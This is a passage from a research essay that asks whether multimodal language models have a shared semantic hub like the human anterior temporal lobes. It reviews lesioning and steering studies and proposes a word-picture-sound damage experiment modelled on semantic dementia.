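In a transformer, the division between MLPs and attention comes closest to the one between knowledge and control. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) builds on earlier research that describes how models recall facts in two steps. First, MLPs add facts about a subject at the positions of its name. Then attention at the end of the prompt selects the fact that answers the question, such as a person's nationality rather than their birth year.

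Paraselli and colleagues studied a harder kind of selection, in which a model has to set aside a fact it has learned. They gave seven models a sentence that contradicted a familiar fact, such as where a building is. Then they asked about that fact, identifying the subject by name or with a picture. They tested each model only on subjects it could identify and facts it had already learned.

Most models usually followed the sentence in the prompt when given a name, but gave the answer learned in training more often when given a picture. The size of this difference varied greatly with the model and the kind of fact. For the locations of buildings, Gemma-3-12B gave the learned answer 2% of the time after a name and 83% after a picture. The same model showed no difference for birth years, and the larger Gemma-3-27B showed little difference for any kind of fact.

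To find the cause, the researchers first switched off MLPs in the early and middle layers at the positions of the name or picture. This made the models much less likely to give the stored answer about a picture, but had less effect after a name. The researchers then blocked attention from the name's positions to the contradictory sentence, which made the stored answer more likely. Restoring the MLPs' normal output as well removed most of that increase, so attention to the sentence must have been suppressing the MLPs that supply the stored fact. Blocking attention from the picture's positions made little difference because there was little suppression to remove.

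Paraselli and colleagues conclude that models take longer to work out what a picture shows, and by then it is too late to suppress the stored fact. Gemma-3-12B doesn't easily fit this explanation, because Venhoff and colleagues found that it identifies pictures from the first layers onwards. But they tested it on 50 everyday classes of object, and a particular building may take longer to identify. Written reasoning also did little to reduce the difference between names and pictures, although it had often helped models recall facts. Adding more visual information to the prompt did reduce the difference.

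These experiments show that a transformer can have separate parts for supplying a fact and for suppressing it, but they do not show a control system like the brain's, which lies largely outside the hub. Attention and MLPs alternate in every layer, including those that contain the shared space, and attention also does work unrelated to control, such as linking a pronoun to a name. Jackson and colleagues found that a network learns concepts best when signals about the task do not reach the hub. In most language models, this depends on the order of the prompt, because a question can change the hidden states at the word "dog" only if it comes before that word.

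## Whether a model can be given semantic dementia

Researchers infer a human hub from what patients lose when disease destroys the ATLs. The evidence for a hub in language models comes mainly from similar hidden states and steering, which don't show what a model would lose without its shared space.

### Steering and dependence

A model could record the mood of a picture in two numbers, one that it also uses for text and one that it uses only for pictures. A happy picture gives 1 and 10, a sad one gives −1 and −10, and the later layers add the two numbers and classify the picture as happy if the total is positive and sad if it is negative. If a researcher takes a vector from happy sentences and uses it to add 20 to the first number, the total for the sad picture rises from −11 to 9, and the model classifies it as happy. If the researcher instead sets the first number to zero, the total only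 changes from −11 to −10, and the model still classifies the picture correctly. Steering with the shared number therefore works in this model, even though the model hardly depends on that number to classify pictures.

A real model can behave in a similarly misleading way. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a direction taken from text to steer Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts sound. With steering, the model reported a happy speaker in every silent recording tested, up from 20% without it. The recordings contained no speaker, so the result shows what the steered neurons can make the model say, not what it uses to recognise a happy voice. To find that out, researchers have to damage the neurons and see what fails.

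### What the damage should do

If a model has a hub like the one in the human theory, damaging that hub should destroy and spare the same abilities as semantic dementia does.

| In semantic dementia | In a model with a damaged shared space |
|---|---|
| Patients have trouble with words, pictures and sounds | Questions about a duck become harder whether the model reads the word, sees a picture or hears a quack |
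| They tend to fail on the same items each time | If the model no longer knows a duck from its picture, it tends not to know it from its name or sound either |
| Rare, atypical and specific knowledge goes first | The model loses "penguin" before "robin", and "bird" before "animal" |
| Grammar, copying and matching by sight survive | The model still writes grammatically, repeats text and picks out identical shapes |

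The third prediction could be more specific. Healthy people recognise something as a bird faster and more accurately than as an animal, but Rogers and colleagues point out that patients with semantic dementia show the opposite pattern. If an intact model also did better with "bird" than with "animal", a reversal after damage would be more convincing than a general fall in accuracy, which almost any damage could cause.

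The last prediction is the hardest to meet. Grammar and copying use the same layers as meaning, so damage to a whole layer is likely to affect all three. To imitate semantic dementia fairly, an experiment would have to damage only the shared directions within the hidden states.

Even then, confusing a horse with a zebra would not be enough to show semantic dementia, because poor semantic control can cause the same mistake. Researchers would therefore need to check whether cues help the damaged model, as they help stroke patients with semantic aphasia.

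### Matching stroke patients

*Giving Deep Neural Networks Semantic Dementia* (2021), a thesis from Radboud University, is the closest precedent. It describes damaging two versions of a network called vNet in places that correspond to where patients' brains had shrunk. Both versions' picture naming considerably resembled the patients'. Unexpectedly, the version trained to sort things into categories resembled the patients more closely than the one trained on meaning. The comparison used only picture naming, so it could not show a loss across modalities.

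Most work on larger models has compared them with stroke patients. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, studied 278 people who had aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke in the left hemisphere. The patients had taken a standard test of naming 175 pictures. The researchers gave the same pictures to LLaVA 1.6 and kept the 158 that the intact model named correctly.

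They then damaged one of the language model's 40 layers at a time, leaving the image encoder and adapter intact. In the chosen layer, they picked between 10% and 100% of the units at random and changed every weight belonging to those units:

- new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)

Here ε is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This damage is severe because a weight changes sign whenever ε is below −1, which happens to about 18% of the affected weights at the lowest noise level and 31% at the highest. The researchers tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, each with 50 random seeds.

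Each answer fell into one of seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, the model could give the correct word, a related word ("moth"), a similar-sounding one ("buttercup"), one that was both ("dragonfly"), an unrelated word ("table"), an invented word ("flitterfly"), or no name at all. A category counted as matched if the model's total was close enough to the patient's, given how much scores varied among 156 people who had taken the test twice. At least one run of the model matched six or more categories for 97.8% of the patients, and all seven for 79.5%.

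### What the search does to the result

These percentages come from choosing the best of 200,000 runs separately for each patient. The match is much less impressive with less searching.

| How the researchers chose the damaged model for each patient | Patients matched on at least six categories |
|---|---|
| Best of 4,000 settings and 50 seeds | 97.8% |
| Best of 4,000 settings with one seed, averaged over seeds | 90.9% |
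| Result of the median seed at the patient's best setting | 55.8% |
| Best of five runs chosen at random | 34.9% |
| One run chosen at random | 13.4% |

Even the 55.8% depends on a setting chosen to fit the patient. Yang and colleagues used the same scores to find each match and to judge it, so they showed that the damaged model can produce a wide range of error totals, including totals like most patients', but not that a matched model predicts anything new about its patient. They could test this by choosing a setting using the scores on half of the pictures and predicting the patient's errors on the other half.

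The seven categories also provide less information than they seem to. Their totals always add up to 175, so any six determine the seventh. Some totals are very small. Patients gave an average of only 1.6 answers that were both related in meaning and similar in sound, so a model that almost never gives such answers should match many patients in that category.

To check whether the matches were due to chance, the researchers compared the damaged model with artificial sets of error totals. The best of five runs of the damaged model matched 34.9% of patients on at least six categories, compared with 25.8% for the best of five artificial sets. When only five categories had to match, the model did no better than the artificial sets. The difference at six is also hard to interpret, because the main text describes the artificial totals as ignoring how categories vary together, while the supplement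 describes them as preserving it.

### Why this is not evidence about a hub

Strokes seldom damage the part of the ATL where the theory puts the centre of the hub, and according to *The role of the right hemisphere in semantic control*, they are even less likely to damage it on both sides. A model that closely matches stroke patients therefore resembles people whose hubs are probably mostly intact.

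The scoring also does not distinguish losing knowledge from failing to control it. Answering "nuts" for a squirrel is typical of semantic aphasia, while "rat" would suggest that the person has confused similar animals. Yang and colleagues count both as related words. They also compare totals, not individual pictures, and do not test the same things in words or sounds. Their results therefore do not address the first two predictions or show whether the model fails first on rare and atypical things.

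The damaged model's answers are some evidence against a selective loss of meaning. It once labeled peas "corn", as a patient with semantic dementia might, but it also labeled a tractor "sassd". Under some kinds of damage, invented words made up about 77% of its answers. People with semantic dementia usually keep the sound structure of their language, so this damage evidently affected more than knowledge of meaning.

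Yang and colleagues caution that similar errors do not imply similar mechanisms. In an earlier study, much the same team tried to connect the model's errors to places in the brain. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) first used a formula to predict, from patients' errors, where strokes had damaged their brains. They then applied the formula to the errors of a damaged LLaVA 1.6 and compared the predicted damage with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. In 67% of the naming conditions, the prediction fitted these patients better than patients chosen at random.

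This result mostly reflects the link between errors and damage in people. The formula uses only a list of error rates, with no information about which layer the researchers damaged, so an invented list that resembled a patient's errors should also produce a prediction that resembled the patient's brain damage. The average improvement in the correlation was only 0.013 for naming, and the formula covered only regions on the left side of the brain.

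The two studies also conflict on how damage to different layers affects naming. Fridriksson and colleagues found that the first five layers were relatively resistant to damage, and that damage to about layers 8 to 20 produced the most related-word errors. Yang and colleagues found that naming quickly collapsed when they damaged the first ten layers, and that related-word errors came mainly from damage to layers 17 to 29. Differences in the noise may explain the conflict, but until someone resolves it, neither study can locate a hub in LLaVA.

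### Damaging attention, MLPs and experts

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five small text models, each with about a billion parameters. They set between a quarter and all of the weights to zero in one part of one layer's attention or MLP. They used another model to check the output for symptoms of aphasia, and compared the results with 6,000 responses from people, most of whom had aphasia.

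Damage to the MLPs produced slightly more unclear, formulaic and off-topic text than damage to attention, which did relatively more harm to fluency and the form of words. This fits the idea that MLPs supply facts, but the differences were only a few percentage points. Damage to early layers affected grammar as well as meaning, whereas semantic dementia spares grammar. Damage beyond about 70% of the models' depth had almost no effect.

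The models' overall symptoms were unlike people's. Graders found unclear meaning in 45% of the human responses and 14% of the models', and trouble finding words in 22% of the human responses and 0.3% of the models'. The models were more likely to get stuck repeating themselves (43%, against 11% for people). Always choosing the most probable next token may have contributed to this, though the difference between attention and MLPs remained when the researchers reduced the repetition.

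The researchers had to damage several layers at once in a model with 7 billion parameters, because damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. This does not show that the model has no hub, since other layers may compensate for the damaged one, much as one ATL can compensate for the loss of the other.

Some models have parts that are easier to damage selectively. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, studied OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight in each layer. They reset one expert's weights to random values, tested the model, and restored the expert before moving on to the next. Some experts mattered more for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, and others for choosing the grammatical sentence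 from a pair.

They then damaged the most important experts in groups. Damaging the experts for grammar produced speech like that in Broca's aphasia, in which people speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words. Damaging the experts for meaning produced something like Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. Retraining the undamaged experts restored much of the lost ability.

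In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added an important control by also damaging random parts of the models. They trained OLMoE and a similar model without experts on the speech of patients with each kind of aphasia to identify the parts most involved. In the original models, damaging the top 2% of these parts lowered scores on a written aphasia test more than damaging the same number of random parts. The effects of targeted and random damage were more distinct in OLMoE than in the model without experts, where both eventually led to similar scores.

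These studies come closer to testing the fourth prediction, because they look for damage that affects meaning and grammar differently. But Wernicke's aphasia is a different condition from semantic dementia, and a model can make errors about whether two sentences are similar while still retaining the information about what a penguin is. Both studies used only text, so they cannot show whether the experts for meaning would also matter for processing a picture of a penguin.

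### Removing what sound and text share

Damaging neurons shared by several modalities is a more direct test, but it can easily break the whole model. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that mattered for solving mathematical problems in both a text model and a related vision model. One pair shared 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons identified in either model. Switching off the shared neurons reduced three vision models' scores on a test of visual mathematics to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons did less harm.

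That control is too weak to show that the neurons are specific to reasoning. Cui and colleagues chose neurons whose removal greatly changed a model's internal output, so switching them off was likely to do more harm than switching off random ones, whatever the task. A score of exactly zero may also mean that the models could no longer produce usable answers.

Lin and colleagues used better controls in October 2026. They studied three models that accept sound and text, and four things a model can recognise in a recording: an animal, a speaker's emotion, a speaker's gender and the language spoken. For each label, such as "angry", they found the MLP neurons that responded most distinctively to matching recordings, and those that responded most distinctively to matching sentences, such as "The speaker feels angry". They counted neurons in both groups as shared.

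Matching sounds and descriptions shared more of these neurons than mismatched ones did. Cosine similarity between whole sets of activations barely distinguished the two, mainly because some labels were similar to everything. Wu and colleagues relied on that kind of comparison, so they could have missed shared information in only a small part of the hidden state.

The researchers then switched off all the shared neurons for one task, enlarging this set until accuracy fell by more than 10% and stayed down. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotion recognition fell after they switched off 1,618 neurons, but accuracy on the other three tasks fell only after 71,812. Accuracy fell first on the targeted task in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Switching off random neurons did much less damage, but switching off the neurons most specific to sound did about as much.

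This is good evidence that these models use the shared neurons to recognise sounds. However, Lin and colleagues measured the effects only on questions about recordings. They did not test whether a model without its shared neurons for anger would also misunderstand a written story about an angry person. The models could need these neurons to understand sounds but not text.

The damage was also more selective than in semantic dementia. Removing the neurons for emotions left knowledge of animals mostly intact, whereas damage to a human hub should affect both. The models may have a separate set of shared neurons for each concept, or the removed neurons may be only the most specialised part of a common code.

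### A test with words, pictures and sounds

A direct test needs an open model that accepts text, images and audio, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, and things that people can recognise from a word, a picture or a sound, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The 86-item battery that Rogers and colleagues built for patients provides a template. It includes 16 sets of three equally familiar things that differ in typicality, and 22 pairs from the same category that differ in familiarity, such as lion and panther. Many of its items make no recognisable sound, so researchers would need a new set. Suppose they find 200 things that the intact model can recognise in all three forms.

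Researchers could use 100 of these things to find the shared space and keep the other 100 for the test. For each of the first 100, they would measure how the model's hidden states for words, pictures and sounds differ from the average for that kind of input. The shared space consists of the directions along which a thing differs from all three averages in the same way.

Other methods could check the choice. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes each feature once by the pictures it responds to and once by the text, and counts it as multimodal if the two descriptions are similar enough. Such methods can miss shared information, since *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that extracted features often respond to only one modality, even in models trained to align images and text.

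Each hidden state then has a part c along the shared directions and a remainder r. If m is the average of c for that kind of input, and s is the severity of the damage from 0 to 1, the researchers would replace each state with:

- damaged state = r + m + (1 − s) × (c − m)

At a severity of 1, the states for a duck and a hammer have the same shared part, but the rest of each state is unchanged. Moving states towards an average also makes them less unusual for the model than setting them to zero would. The researchers would have to do this in several neighbouring layers, because a later layer might otherwise rebuild what they removed.

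Researchers would ask the same questions about each thing whether the model received its name, picture or sound, such as whether it lays eggs or which other object goes with it. Some questions should involve no naming. Noonan, Garrard and colleagues (2013), in *Demonstrating the Qualitative Differences between Semantic Aphasia and Semantic Dementia*, showed patients pictures of real objects beside altered versions, some more plausible for their category and some less. A model with a damaged hub should choose an altered animal over the real one more often when the altered one looks more typical.

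The model would answer all of these questions in text, so damage to its ability to answer could look like a loss of knowledge across all three inputs. The tests of grammar, copying and matching should therefore use the same form of answer. Damage to other directions would help to rule out a general breakdown:

| Directions damaged | Knowledge from words | Knowledge from pictures | Knowledge from sounds | Grammar and copying |
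|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Worse | Worse | Worse | Little change |
| Used only for pictures | Little change | Worse | Little change | Little change |
| Random, with the same size of change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Random, with the same loss of knowledge | Worse | Worse | Worse | Probably worse |

The last row is the most important control. Almost any damage might make a model fail on rare things before common ones, so damaging the shared directions has to produce a more selective loss than random damage that harms knowledge equally. To avoid the problem with searching, the researchers should choose the layers and severity using the first 100 things, then report every run on the second 100.

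Item consistency needs a similar comparison. Suppose the damaged model fails on 30 of the 100 things when given their names and on 30 when given their pictures. If the failures were independent, it would fail on about 9 things both times. But if half of the things are familiar and fail 10% of the time, while the other half fail 50% of the time, familiarity alone raises the expected number to 13. To support a shared store, the number of things failed both times would have to be clearly higher than 13, and higher than the number after random damage that causes the same loss of knowledge.

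If the damage instead impaired the model's responses to pictures and sounds but not to words, the model would need the shared space to reach its knowledge from pictures and sounds, but not from text. If the damage affected only the 100 things used to find the directions, the model would have shared codes for particular concepts but no general hub. If a cue restored most answers, the damage would look more like semantic aphasia.

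Retraining would allow another comparison with patients, since hub theorists expect survivors of herpes encephalitis to relearn man-made things more easily than animals. Researchers could damage the shared directions once in one copy of a model and retrain the rest of it, then do the same with a second copy but keep increasing the damage during retraining. If the model's hub works like the human one, the first copy should recover its knowledge of tools better than its knowledge of animals, while the second should keep losing both.
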